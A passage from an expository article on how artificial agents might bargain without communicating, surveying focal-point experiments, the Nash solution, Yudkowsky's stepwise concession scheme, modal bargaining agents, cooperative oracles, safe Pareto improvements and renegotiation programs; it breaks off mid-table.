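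Treutlein argues that the Nash solution could be a rule that both agents arrive at without talking. An agent can treat its own choice of rule as evidence about what others will choose only if the rule is simple enough for them to have found it too. The Nash solution is simple because it just maximizes the product of the gains. Several sets of axioms also lead to it. One set replaces the independence axiom with the requirement that, in larger groups, if some agents' payoffs stay fixed and the rest renegotiate among themselves, the rest get the same payoffs as before. Models of negotiation also support the rule.

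Treutlein searched Google Scholar and found more than ten times as many papers linking such models to the Nash solution as to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. He concedes that this may partly reflect Nash's fame and earlier publication. Still, he thinks it reasonable to expect that agents in many parts of the universe would discover such a simple rule early.

He calls the argument informal. It assumes that if one agent looks for plausible axioms and finds them, a similar agent will find the same ones. He describes this as a judgment of psychological plausibility that isn't based on an equilibrium analysis. Even if he is right, the agents could measure their gains from different disagreement points and so choose different divisions.

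### Experiments with labels

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested whether labels still help people coordinate when the payoffs are slightly unequal. In one game, two players each chose between the Sears Tower and another Chicago skyscraper, trying to match. When a match paid both players equally, 90 percent of 60 subjects chose the Sears Tower, so two randomly selected subjects would have matched 82 percent of the time.

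In another version, a match paid one player $100 and the other $101, and the choice of building determined who got the extra dollar. Only 60 percent of 99 subjects chose the Sears Tower. At that rate, two players would match about 52 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent they would get by tossing coins. The instructions, which Crawford and colleagues published in a web appendix, asked subjects to imagine that they were playing, so this result alone is weak evidence of how people behave with real money at stake.

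Other games in the study used the labels X and Y. A match paid one player $5 and the other at least as much, and when the payoffs differed, each player did better under a different label. Isoni and colleagues give these results:

| Larger payoff | Players choosing X | Expected rate of matching |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 (equal) | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $6.00 | 48% | 46% |
| $10.00 | 48% | 47% |

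A difference of ten cents made players match less often than they would have by tossing coins. At $5.10, the players who would have earned more from X chose it less often than the others did. At $6 and $10, most players in both roles chose the option that paid them more, so they also tended to choose differently from each other.

Raising the stakes doesn't solve the problem. *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* reports that higher stakes made people coordinate on the salient label more often when payoffs were equal, but made no difference when payoffs were unequal.

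### Experiments that look like bargaining

The game in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) resembles dividing something more closely than a choice between X and Y does. Discs worth various sums of money lay on a grid of squares, with one player's base on the left and the other's on the right. Each player privately claimed some of the discs. If they claimed none of the same discs, each received the value of the discs they had claimed. Otherwise both got nothing.

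In some games each player had one disc nearby, which suggested that the players should each take the closer one. In others the discs were equally far from both bases. The percentages below are the players' expected earnings as a share of the total value of the discs:

| Values of the two discs | One disc near each player | Both discs equally far |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
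| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

The position of the discs helped considerably when they were worth 6 and 5, unlike the label X in the earlier experiment. But it helped less as the conflict grew, and made almost no difference when the discs were worth 10 and 1.

Unequal payoffs usually come with a conflict over which outcome to choose. A later experiment separated the two with a story about a couple choosing which of two pizza restaurants to meet at for dinner. One partner likes pizza more than the other does, so their payoffs are unequal wherever they meet, but neither prefers a particular restaurant. Players agreed more often in this game than in games where they preferred different outcomes, even when one got 17 and the other got 4. Isoni and colleagues conclude that conflict of interest is the main obstacle, although inequality matters too.

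Hiding the conflict of interest from players doesn't help much. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019), some players chose without knowing the other player's payoffs, so they couldn't tell whether their interests conflicted. They still acted on what they knew about their own payoffs, though this couldn't help them coordinate. The positions of the discs had only small effects.

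### When two standards of fairness compete

A 1992 experiment by Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden comes closest to the demand game. Two players held four cards each from a pack of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, and all the other combinations were worthless. Each player demanded part of the £10, and they got what they had asked for if the demands added up to no more than £10. When each held two aces, 95 percent of players demanded £5. When one held three aces and the other held one, they could divide the money equally or in proportion to the aces:

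| Demand | Players with three aces | Players with one ace |
|---|---|---|
| £7.50 | 12% | |
| £6.00 | 24% | |
| £5.00 | 52% | 48% |
| £2.50 | | 33% |

Some players made other demands. The 24 percent who demanded £6 seem to have looked for a compromise between the two rules. But £6 clashed with the demands of the 48 percent who asked for £5, so it was worth at most £3.12 on average, compared with at most £3.90 for demanding £7.50 and at least £4.05 for demanding £5. An agent that is unsure which of two rules its opponent will use can likewise do worse by compromising than by following either one.

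In experiments that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran from 1979, two players negotiated how to divide 100 lottery tickets, and each player's tickets gave a chance of winning that player's own prize. The Nash solution divides the tickets equally even if one prize is $30 and the other is $10. Pairs often did so when each player knew only their own prize, but when both knew both prizes, they often equalized their expected winnings instead, which would mean 25 tickets for the player with the $30 prize and 75 for the other. These players could talk, but their agreements suggest that the Nash solution isn't the obvious choice for people who can compare their gains in dollars.

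The outcome that stands out may not even be efficient. Isoni and colleagues studied games with three options, two of which gave the players 10 and 9 or 9 and 10. When the third option gave both players 9, 69 percent chose it, though either of the others would have given one player more without giving the other less. Any bargaining rule that requires an efficient outcome would exclude that option. When the third option instead gave the players 9 and 8, only 5.6 percent chose it.

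### What human players can and cannot show

People may choose an equal split because they dislike inequality, feel guilty about taking more, or follow a social norm, so its popularity doesn't prove that they are using it to coordinate. Isoni and colleagues therefore put more weight on experiments with labels, because few people care about a label such as X for its own sake.

People also share a culture, but two programs by different designers may not. In a 2014 experiment by Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing, pairs of Americans and pairs of Indians chose among three colors. Indian players were more likely to follow a cue that pointed to an unequal outcome, while Americans responded more strongly to one that pointed to an equal outcome.

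People may succeed partly because some think further ahead than others. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* analyzes games like the meeting game this way. A level-1 player assumes that the other chooses at random, so it goes to its own favorite place. A level-2 player expects this and goes there too, in effect treating the level-1 player as a first mover. If half of all players are of each type, two players paired at random meet half the time, compared with 4/9 of the time in the game's random equilibrium. Two level-2 players would each go to the other's favorite place and miss each other, so this doesn't help equally sophisticated agents.

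Others explain people's success by team reasoning, in which each player asks what would be best for the pair and does their part. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025) reports a test in which 100 people played 24 games with discs. In these games, players lost only the discs that both had claimed, so claiming every disc could never leave a player worse off than claiming fewer. Depending on the game, between 35 and 63 percent claimed every disc. Most of the rest claimed a share from the most equal division that left no disc unclaimed, as team reasoning predicts.

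Team reasoning resembles superrationality and has the same difficulty when nothing distinguishes the players. At best, each player randomly claims one half of a suitable division of the discs, so there is only a 50% chance that exactly one player claims any given disc.

An experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues (1993) shows that people can also treat order in time as a focal point. Two players had to choose compatible actions, but each preferred a different outcome, which gave them 600 points and the other player 200. Without any cue, they reached the row player's favorite outcome 19 percent of the time. When the row player chose first but the other player couldn't see the choice, the figure was 62 percent. When the row player could send a nonbinding message, it was 96 percent. The second player couldn't respond to the unseen choice, so the row player wasn't a first mover in the logical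 sense, but people behaved much as if the row player were one.

These experiments give a designer reason not to rely on a cue just because both agents can see it, though they can't show that idealized agents would fail wherever people do. Researchers often attribute the result at $5.10 to uncertainty about the other player's choice, not to simple selfishness. Better reasoning might not remove this uncertainty, because both outcomes are equilibria. Schelling's rational player should accept the smaller share only if she is confident that the other player will claim the larger one.

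### Bargaining over rules

If the agents disagree about which rule to use, they could try to settle that first. In the lopsided demand game, the choice between equal gains and equal shares has these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B uses equal gains | B uses equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses equal gains** | 6.5, 3.5 | 3, 0 |
| **A uses equal shares** | 5, 3.5 | 5, 5 |

Choosing a rule is another bargaining problem. It is an equilibrium for both agents to use equal gains, and also for both to use equal shares. Both equilibria are efficient, but A prefers the first and B prefers the second. To choose between them, the agents need a rule for choosing rules. If that rule is equal gains, measured from the clash, they choose equal gains, and if it is equal shares, they choose equal shares. So they still have to choose between the same two rules, and the same will happen at the next level.

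A designer could give the agent a list of acceptable rules instead of insisting on one. In a discussion of commitment races, one participant suggested that an agent commit early to agreeing with future partners on a model of the world and then applying an accepted rule, such as the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The agent could then keep learning about the world without its commitment becoming outdated. But the participant acknowledged that choosing which rules to accept was still an equilibrium selection problem.

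Suppose A and B can read each other's lists and will use any rule that appears on both. If B accepts both equal gains and equal shares while A accepts only equal gains, they use equal gains and A gets 6.5. So A has a reason to remove equal shares from its list, and B has a similar reason to remove equal gains. If both do, their lists have nothing in common. The other agent can exploit the flexibility of an agent with a long list, just as it can exploit a program that backs down to avoid a clash.

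The participants also discussed giving the agent a separate module that could accept an unfamiliar rule if the other side gave good reasons for it. It would reason about focal points and universal principles rather than expected payoffs, so that it wouldn't start bullying the other side or giving in to threats. The participant who proposed it didn't know how to make a commitment flexible enough to allow this.

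### Selecting an equilibrium from the payoffs

Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to answer the question for games in general in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). Two of their criteria are payoff dominance and risk dominance. Payoff dominance rejects an equilibrium if another is better for everyone. In the demand game, this rules out the equilibrium in which both agents demand 10, but it leaves every efficient split, because moving from one to another always hurts someone.

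Risk dominance compares how much confidence in the other agent each equilibrium requires. In the game of choosing rules, A should use equal gains if the probability that B will use it is above 4/7, and B should use it if the probability that A will is above 3/10. Both agents choose equal gains in 30 percent of all possible pairs of these probabilities, and both choose equal shares in about 17 percent. In the other 53 percent, their best replies don't match. Equal gains is therefore risk-dominant, and it gives the same division as the Nash solution.

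The two criteria can select different equilibria. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* discusses the economist Lawrence Summers's example of a bank run, which we can reduce to two investors. If both stay invested, each gains 1. An investor who stays alone loses 10, and one who withdraws gets 0. Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium where both stay, while risk dominance selects the one where both withdraw, since staying is worthwhile only if the other investor stays with a probability above 10/11.

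Risk dominance doesn't help in the meeting game, because going north and going south do equally well in the comparison. As Crawford and colleagues note, traditional game theory ignores labels, so risk dominance can't use the names "north" and "south" to break the tie. The comparison also relies on a fixed probability that B will use a certain rule, and A has no single probability to use if A's choice of rule is evidence of B's. Even where risk dominance gives an answer, it is another rule that both agents would have to adopt, and B has no more reason to adopt it than to adopt equal gains directly.

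### Scoring joint policies

Some people hope that updateless agents could choose a single policy that covers both of them. Each agent would rank joint policies, which specify what both agents do in every situation. To do this, it would use a social choice rule, which combines individual preferences into a collective ranking. If both agents used the same rule and had the same beliefs, they would agree on which policies ranked highest.

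The choice of scoring rule again determines the division. In the lopsided demand game, adding up the units gives every exact split a score of 10. Scoring a split by its smaller share selects 5 and 5, as does multiplying the shares. Scoring it by the smaller of the two agents' gains, compared with what each would get in a clash, selects 6.5 and 3.5, as does multiplying those gains. The agents can't settle the matter by voting either, because two voters who disagree will tie. The commenter who suggested this approach said it depends on the agents agreeing on how to resolve conflicts of interest, but A and B lack that agreement.

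### Tossing a shared coin

A coin that both agents can see could break the tie. If they use equal gains on heads and equal shares on tails, A expects 5.75 and B expects 4.25, so each does better than under the rule it likes less. As in the meeting game, both have to use the same coin, because if each tosses its own, A expects only 4.875 and B only 3.

Agents that can see each other could agree on a coin to flip, but agents that can't interact may not have a shared one. Treutlein notes that agents in separate parts of a large universe would randomize independently unless they had a device that gave correlated results. They might instead use a mathematical fact that neither has worked out yet, such as whether the billionth digit of pi is even. But they would have to choose the same digit and interpret it the same way. An agent that had already calculated many digits could favor a digit that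 gave it the result it wanted.

The agents also have to agree on the odds of using each rule. If they use equal gains with probability w, A expects 5 + 1.5w and B expects 5 − 1.5w, so choosing w amounts to choosing an expected division between the ones the two rules give. Even odds may be a natural focal point when there are exactly two rules. But if the agents draw from a longer list with equal chances, each designer has a reason to add several variants of the rule that favors its agent.

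### When the payoffs don't determine the actions

Even agents who agree on a rule, a disagreement point and the resulting payoffs may choose incompatible actions. In the earlier example, two agents followed different plans for reaching the Nash solution, and one ended up worse off than it would have been without a compromise.

Their total payoff was still the same, so the mistake only moved payoffs from one agent to the other. Treutlein proves more generally that when payoffs are additive, the result is always efficient if each agent independently chooses an action that could form part of the selected outcome.

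Without additive payoffs, a mismatch can waste the whole gain. The couple in the pizza game have nothing to bargain over, because both restaurants give them the same payoffs. But they get nothing if they choose different restaurants, and a bargaining rule can't determine which one to choose. They can use labels to choose instead, and neither has a reason to resist a cue, because neither prefers one restaurant to the other.

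Some payoffs require more complicated coordination than others. In *Real-Time Tacit Bargaining, Payoff Focality, and Coordination Complexity*, Luhan, Poulsen and Roos (2017) had players build up earnings over time without communicating. If every available allocation favors one player or the other, for example, they can earn equal totals only by dividing their time between different allocations. They found that behavior depended both on how much a pair of payoffs stood out and on how complicated it was to coordinate on. Two agents could therefore agree that equal totals were fair and still fail to reach them because each expected a different order of turns.

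## Limiting the loss when demands do not match

A designer who can't be sure that the other agent will use the same rule can still try to reduce the loss from a mismatch. If A demands 6.5 in the lopsided demand game and B demands 5, their demands overlap by only 1.5, but they lose all 7 units of gain. Either agent could prevent this by giving way, but an agent known to give way will face larger demands. The agent therefore needs a way to give up something without making it profitable for others to demand more.

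### Refusing in proportion

Suppose A and B have 10 units to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. B thinks an even split is fair, but A proposes to keep 6. If B always accepts such proposals, A has a reason to make them. If B always refuses, both get nothing because of a one-unit disagreement. B can instead resist as it did in Chicken, by accepting with a probability just under 5/6. A then expects just under 5 units (6 × 5/6 = 5), so it would have done slightly better by proposing an even split.

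More generally, let F be the payoff that B considers fair for A, let d be what A gets if there is no deal, and let x be what A asks for. If B accepts with probability p, A expects px + (1 − p)d. This is less than F when

p < (F − d) / (x − d).

The larger the demand, the more often B refuses. With F at 5 and d at 0, B accepts a demand of 9 with probability just under 5/9. In an example from an online comment by Shlomi, a fair deal would give two traders $10 each, but the first proposes $15 for itself and $4 for the second. The second trader should accept with probability just under 2/3.

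This policy also lowers B's expected payoff. When A asks for 6, B expects 4 × 5/6, or about 3.33, instead of the 4 it would get by accepting. If A honestly believes that 6 is its fair share, the two agents together expect about 8.33 units instead of 10, so they lose about 1.67 units on average because of a disagreement over 1 unit.

The rule as stated needs one agent to make a proposal and the other to answer it. Agents that choose simultaneously in a logical sense could instead each choose at random between insisting on their own demand and giving way, which means taking what the other's demand leaves. In the lopsided game, B should give way to A's demand of 6.5 with a probability just under (5 − 3)/(6.5 − 3), or 4/7. A should give way to B's demand of 5 with a probability just under 3.5/5, or 7/10. A then expects just under 5 if it insists and gets 5 if it gives way. B gets about 3.5 either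 way.

So each agent ends up with roughly what the other considers fair, and they lose about 1.5 units on average instead of 7. But about 13 percent of the time both insist and they still clash completely, which may be unacceptable if a clash means war.

B also has to know what A can do after a refusal. If A can take the same proposal to a second agent that follows B's policy, it gets 6 units with probability 35/36, or 5.83 on average, so A gains by asking for 6 after all. To prevent this, B and the second agent would each have to accept with a probability below about 0.59. An agent may also lie about its payoffs, which Shlomi considers a weakness of every bargaining method that aims for efficient outcomes.

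### Conceding step by step

In a 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky proposed a method that doesn't use random refusals. His example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma between agents that can read each other's code. In each round, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over the four rounds, each agent gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

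Suppose B's code will cooperate in three rounds out of four, but only if A cooperates in all four. A would get 9 and B would get 14. A does better than under mutual defection, but Yudkowsky thinks A should refuse, because otherwise every agent that reads A's code will offer it only this deal.

But B might honestly believe that the fair outcome is 11 for A and 13 for B. If A accepted that, it would reward agents for adopting convenient ideas of fairness. Yudkowsky suggests that A could accept 10 for itself and 11 for B. B then gets less than the 12 it would have had under A's idea of fairness, so it hasn't profited from the disagreement. A gets less than the 11 it would have had under B's idea, so A hasn't profited either, and B can accept the deal. Both still get more than 8.

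In the general case, each agent lists outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later outcome is worse for both agents and more unfair to the agent writing the list. In Yudkowsky's example, the list begins (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), with the writer's own payoff first. The agents look for an outcome that both accept. If the lists end before they find one, they fall back on the Nash equilibrium.

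Suppose A uses this list, and B thinks that A should get 95 and B should get 105. B also gives up 2 units of its own for each unit it takes from A. Their lists, with A's payoff first in both, are these:

| Concessions made | A's list | B's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 100 | 95, 105 |
| 1 | 98, 99 | 94, 103 |
| 2 | 96, 98 | 93, 101 |
| 3 | 94, 97 | 92, 99 |
| 4 | 92, 96 | 91, 97 |
| 5 | 90, 95 | 90, 95 |

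They meet at 90 for A and 95 for B. B would have got 100 if it had shared A's idea of fairness, so it lost 5 by claiming 5 extra units. If it had claimed 110, they would have met at 80 for A and 90 for B, and B would have lost 10.

How much each agent loses depends on how steeply the lists descend. Let s be the amount an agent takes from the other for each unit it gives up itself, which is 1/2 in the table. If B claims g units more than A considers fair, then compared with A's fair outcome,

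- A loses g/(1 − s);
- B loses sg/(1 − s).

With s at 0.1, a disagreement over 5 units would leave A with 94.4 and B with 99.4. In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong suggested setting s to zero, so that each agent gets exactly what the other considers fair. A would then get 95 and B would get 100, more than either would get with any positive s.

But B then loses nothing by claiming more. One commenter imagined "pirates", agents that care first about their own payoff and, when that is unaffected, prefer the other agent to get less. A pirate in B's position would claim the whole amount, but a small penalty is enough to deter it.

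It takes a larger penalty to stop an agent that hopes to meet someone who will simply accept its claim. Suppose a share e of B's possible opponents will do so, giving B an extra g units, and the rest follow A's method. B's average gain from the claim is

eg − (1 − e)sg/(1 − s),

which is positive whenever e is greater than s. So a value of 1/2 deters B unless most of its opponents are pushovers, while a value of 0.1 fails if more than a tenth of them are. A participant in the discussion made this argument without the formula, and noted that if everyone responds by adopting the skewed standard, they destroy a great deal of value when they meet each other. A designer who expects honest disagreement wants a small s, and one who expects opportunists wants a large one.

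The scheme also assumes that each agent already has a way to identify the fair outcome. Yudkowsky calls this way "magical" and asks only how to use it safely. If B's idea of fairness is extreme enough, the lists may have no entry in common.

### Formal versions

The mathematician Patrick LaVictoire's modal bargaining agents (2015) are part of an effort to extend this kind of bargaining to programs that, like FairBot, reason about each other by proof. "Modal" refers to the logic of provability. Such a program could go down its list of outcomes and, for each one, look for a proof that the other program will do its part.

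The later entries raise a difficulty that FairBot doesn't face. To predict that A will settle for its sixth outcome, B has to prove that A's first five searches fail, and a consistent proof system of the usual kind can't prove that it won't prove something false. Using a stronger proof system for each later entry can get around this. A comment under *A closer look at modal bargaining agents* sketches an agent that similarly works in stages. It takes its nth action if it can prove that a payoff of at least the nth level first becomes provable at stage n. The commenter hadn't yet tested the idea.

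Scott Garrabrant's *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) replaces lists with sets. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited, though it may be happy to exploit others. The procedure keeps only the outcomes in every player's fair set, then picks one that is efficient among them.

In Garrabrant's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q. Player 1 gets 2q − p and player 2 gets 2p − q. If each player objects only to cooperating more than the other does, player 1's fair set is p ≤ q and player 2's is q ≤ p. Both conditions hold only when p = q, and the best such outcome is full cooperation, which gives each player 1.

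In his next example, each player thinks that it should cooperate only 90 percent of the time while the other always cooperates. This would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. For each unit by which it falls short of 1.1, it insists that the other get 0.1 less than 0.8. If both end up with the same payoff u, then

u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u),

so u is about 0.77. Each player is a little selfish, and together they lose almost a quarter of what full cooperation would have given them.

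Garrabrant proves that the fair sets have an outcome in common if each player has some response it considers nonexploited, whatever the other players do, and these responses vary continuously in a certain sense. In the demand game, an agent that objects to every outcome in which it gets less than 5 fails this condition, because it cannot get 5 if the other demands 9. To meet the condition, it would have to accept clashing as a response. The common outcome that the theorem guarantees may therefore be a bad one.

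The procedure also doesn't always pick a single outcome. If player 2 is willing to cooperate unconditionally, every value of p gives an efficient outcome, including the one where player 1 always defects. A later post in the *Cooperative Oracles* series adds a third player who can't act and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. Any change that helps the first two players hurts the third, so every outcome counts as efficient, including mutual defection. The post generalizes the procedure to deal with such bystanders.

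### Opponents who don't respond

All these methods make higher demands less profitable, so they influence only opponents who take this into account. DiGiovanni's objection to resisting commitments therefore applies here too. He argues that unless the other agent chooses its policy in response, refusing demands in proportion to their unfairness solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents do it.

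If an agent has already committed to demanding 9, for example, accepting with probability 5/9 gives B about 0.56 units instead of 1 and deters nobody. If B also demands 9 unconditionally, because it expects most agents to give in, neither agent's idea of proportion affects the outcome.

### Making the clash itself less costly

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer looked for ways to improve what happens after agents make their demands, without trying to change the demands. They called such a change in how agents play a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves each agent at least as well off as in the original game, however the agents would have played it.

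Two countries that would otherwise go to war over some territory could tell their negotiators to hold a lottery in which each side's chance of winning the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Neither side has to change its demands or its view of what is fair, and both avoid the losses from fighting.

A safe improvement on a game is better whichever equilibrium the players would have reached in the original. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary choice between games. For example, whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or take $5 each may depend on which equilibrium they would reach in Chicken.

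*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example in which B can concede as well as swerve or dare. Conceding gives A 8 and B nothing, whatever A does. B would never choose it, since swerving always gives B more. But conceding produces a larger total than any other outcome, and the agents can use that larger total if they can commit to payments.

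They agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and that they will then carry out a prearranged action for each combination. For example, if A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve", B concedes and A pays B 3. The payoffs, with A's first, change as follows:

| | Original game | New game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
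| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This only changes the units and zero point of each agent's utility, so an agent that would have dared in the original game should write "dare" in the new one. Neither agent does worse in any outcome, and a crash becomes much less serious. The agents don't have to agree on what would have happened otherwise.

The argument relies on the agents playing the two games in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, states this assumption explicitly. The agents might play the games differently if, for instance, they had learned to fear real crashes but had no experience with marks on paper.

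This method can't help in the lopsided demand game, even with payments. If an outcome already has the highest possible total, any change that makes one agent better off in that outcome makes the other worse off, so the new game must keep that outcome's payoffs the same. In the demand game, every exact split has the highest total, so these payoffs are all fixed. The new payoffs must also be a straight-line function of the old ones, and a straight line that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves them all unchanged, including those from a clash.

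Chicken with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 has a similar problem. Mutual swerving gives the highest total payoff, so the new game must keep the payoff of 3 unchanged. But a linear rescaling of the payoffs that keeps 3 fixed and raises the lower payoffs would reduce the payoff of 4.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem by bringing in an outsider who can bet on the result. In the lopsided game, A and B could agree to divide the 10 units even after a clash, keeping only the 3 and 0 they would otherwise have had and paying the other 7 to whoever holds a security. A buyer who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a clash would pay up to 1.4 units for the security. A and B share the price equally, so each gains up to 0.7 units whatever they demand.

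The agents must not commit to any demands before the sale, since they could otherwise raise the price by making a clash more likely. The buyer must have no influence over their choices, and the agents must not learn the price until they have chosen. Agents who can't contact anyone else before choosing can't use this method.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three by three to nine by nine. Allowing payments made safe improvements more common and more valuable. But it also tended to make agreeing on which improvement to use harder, because players could divide the benefits in more ways. Because of this difficulty, which Oesterheld and Conitzer had called the selection problem, two agents who have failed to agree on a division may also fail to agree on how to limit the loss.

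### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, look for improvements that agents would choose individually. Their agents submit programs that can read each other, as in the literature on program equilibrium, but may have mistaken beliefs about which program the other will submit. The authors add a second stage to each program. A renegotiation program contains a default program, which makes the demands its designer would have chosen anyway, and works as follows:

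1. Check whether the other program is a renegotiation program. If not, do what the default program would do against it.
2. If it is, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If the result is inefficient, look up a replacement that is at least as good for both agents.
4. If the other program has chosen the same replacement, carry it out. Otherwise, do what the default program did in step 2.

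Suppose both defaults demand 9 in the game with possible demands of 1, 5 and 9. If both programs have 5 and 5 as the replacement for clashing demands, each agent gets 5. If the defaults had demanded 9 and 1, the programs would have kept those demands.

The program that backs down when demands clash gave A a reason to demand more from B. A renegotiation program differs in when it changes its behavior, and A's extra demand doesn't make it give way in either of two cases. In the first, A's program doesn't renegotiate and contains the clause "demand more from programs that renegotiate". B's program then stops at step 1 and plays its default, so it doesn't lower its demand to accommodate A. In the second, A's program renegotiates and has the clause in its default. Step 2 then runs that default against B's default, where the clause has nothing to detect.

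DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an agent never expects to lose by adding renegotiation to its default program, as long as it is certain that others won't punish it for doing so. Not punishing it means that, if the programs don't end up renegotiating, the others' programs respond to the renegotiation program exactly as they would have responded to the default.

### How much renegotiation can guarantee

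The selection problem reappears in step 4. If A's replacement for the clash gives 9 to A and 1 to B, and B's gives the reverse, the programs go back to the clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable replacements. If the sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap.

If both agents demand 9, A can include in its set every outcome that gives B exactly 1 and A at least 1. In this game's payoff table, these are (1, 1), (5, 1) and (9, 1), with A's payoff first. B can include (1, 1), (1, 5) and (1, 9) in its set. Only (1, 1) is in both sets, so each agent gets 1 instead of nothing.

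A risks little by adding these outcomes because none gives B more than 1, the least B gets in any efficient outcome. If A also offered (5, 5), B might remove (9, 1) from its own set to make the even split more likely. A program can also make its set depend on the other program's set. It can then offer the modest outcome only to opponents with whom it would otherwise reach a worse one, so the offer doesn't prevent a better deal.

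Under the paper's assumptions, each agent is willing to extend its set in this way. If all do, each gets at least the lowest payoff it could have in any efficient outcome. This combination of payoffs is called the Pareto meet minimum, following the economist Matthew Rabin. Agents may do no better than this, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

The guarantee's value depends on the game. With demands of 1, 5 and 9, it saves 2 of the 10 units that a clash would waste. In the full demand game, where an agent can demand anything from 0 to 10, the efficient splits include one that gives A nothing and one that gives B nothing. The guaranteed payoffs are then zero, the same as in a clash.

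The result also depends on what the agents believe:

- Each must be certain that a program that doesn't renegotiate will respond to a renegotiation program just as it would to the default inside it.
- Each must be certain that if it adds the modest outcomes to its set, the other program will leave its own set unchanged or add some of the same outcomes.

Even then, the proof shows only that an agent expects to do no worse with the larger set, so the result also requires assuming that indifferent agents choose it. Both programs must also use the same selection rule. The choice of rule needn't create a new conflict of interest, since the agents could adjust their sets to get the same results under a different rule. But designers who can't communicate could still choose different rules, like the couple who go to different pizza restaurants.

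The Center on Long-Term Risk warns in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) that an agent afraid of being exploited might base its demands on crude signs of what the other agent is like, which could include a willingness to renegotiate. It might then refuse to renegotiate and demand more from agents that are willing. The modest outcomes also give the other agent less to lose by renegotiating aggressively. The center thinks an agent could probably fix this by making its offer conditional, but hasn't confirmed that formally.

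### Why an agent might opt out

An agent may also refuse to take part because it expects the other to demand more once conflict is less harmful. DiGiovanni first raised this objection to Yudkowsky's stepwise scheme, with an example about two AI systems: Friendly, which shares human values, and Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if there is no scheme, and it doesn't mind conflict very much. If Clippy joins the scheme, Friendly will know that the worst kind of conflict is ruled out and may demand more, so Clippy opts out.

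In the game with three possible demands, suppose B demands 9 and thinks that A will ask for 1 with probability 0.6 and for 9 otherwise. B then expects 5.4. If the agents agree to take 1 each after a clash, and A's behavior doesn't change, B expects 5.8. But if A asks for 1 with probability q under this scheme, B expects 1 + 8q, which is less than 5.4 when q is below 0.55. So the scheme makes B worse off if it causes even a small drop in that probability, from 0.6 to below 0.55.

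The scheme gives A a good reason to change its behavior. When the other agent demands 9, A gets 1 by giving in and, without the scheme, nothing by demanding 9 too. With the scheme, A gets 1 either way, so it no longer faces the loss that had made it willing to give in.

As a repair, DiGiovanni proposes that Friendly commit to demanding no more if Clippy takes part than it would have demanded otherwise. This commitment is hard to make credible. Clippy can check what Friendly demands, but it also needs to know what Friendly would have demanded if it had expected Clippy to opt out, and many things may have influenced Friendly's decision in the meantime. Whether the repair works also depends on what Friendly infers from Clippy's choice to take part or stay out.

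The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two conditions that Clippy might impose. The first is that Friendly's demands don't depend on whether Clippy actually takes part. Basic renegotiation programs can satisfy this, because the default program makes the same demands either way, and anyone who can read the code can check. The second, stricter condition is that the demands don't depend on whether Friendly expected Clippy to take part. The code can't show whether this holds, since Friendly's designer may have written a default demand of 9 instead of 5 because renegotiation would reduce the loss from a clash. The center leaves open whether bargainers would insist on the stricter condition.

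If they would, the order in which an agent makes its decisions matters. A surrogate goal is one that an agent adopts so that others will threaten it instead of something the agent originally cared about. In the example of the button that makes A lose 10 units, A could come to care about a worthless token and give in to threats against it just as readily. B would have as much bargaining power as before, but carrying out its threat would destroy only the token. If A chose its demands before adopting this goal, knowing that it would adopt it later, it would have little to lose by demanding too much, whereas if it adopted the goal first, it would already care about the token when it chose what to demand.

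## Choosing a demand when the other agent's reasoning is uncertain

The agent still has to choose a demand, whatever safeguards a designer adds. If the designer can't assume that the other agent will follow the same rule or play its part in a particular equilibrium, the agent can use its own beliefs to assign a probability to each demand the other might make, then make the demand that gives it the highest expected payoff.

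### Working from beliefs

Suppose A and B have 10 units to divide, get nothing if they clash, and can each demand 3, 5 or 7. A demand of 3 is compatible with anything B asks for. A demand of 5 succeeds if B asks for 3 or 5, and a demand of 7 succeeds only if B asks for 3. A's expected payoffs under two sets of beliefs are these:

| A's probabilities that B demands 3, 5 and 7 | A demands 3 | A demands 5 | A demands 7 |
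|---|---|---|---|
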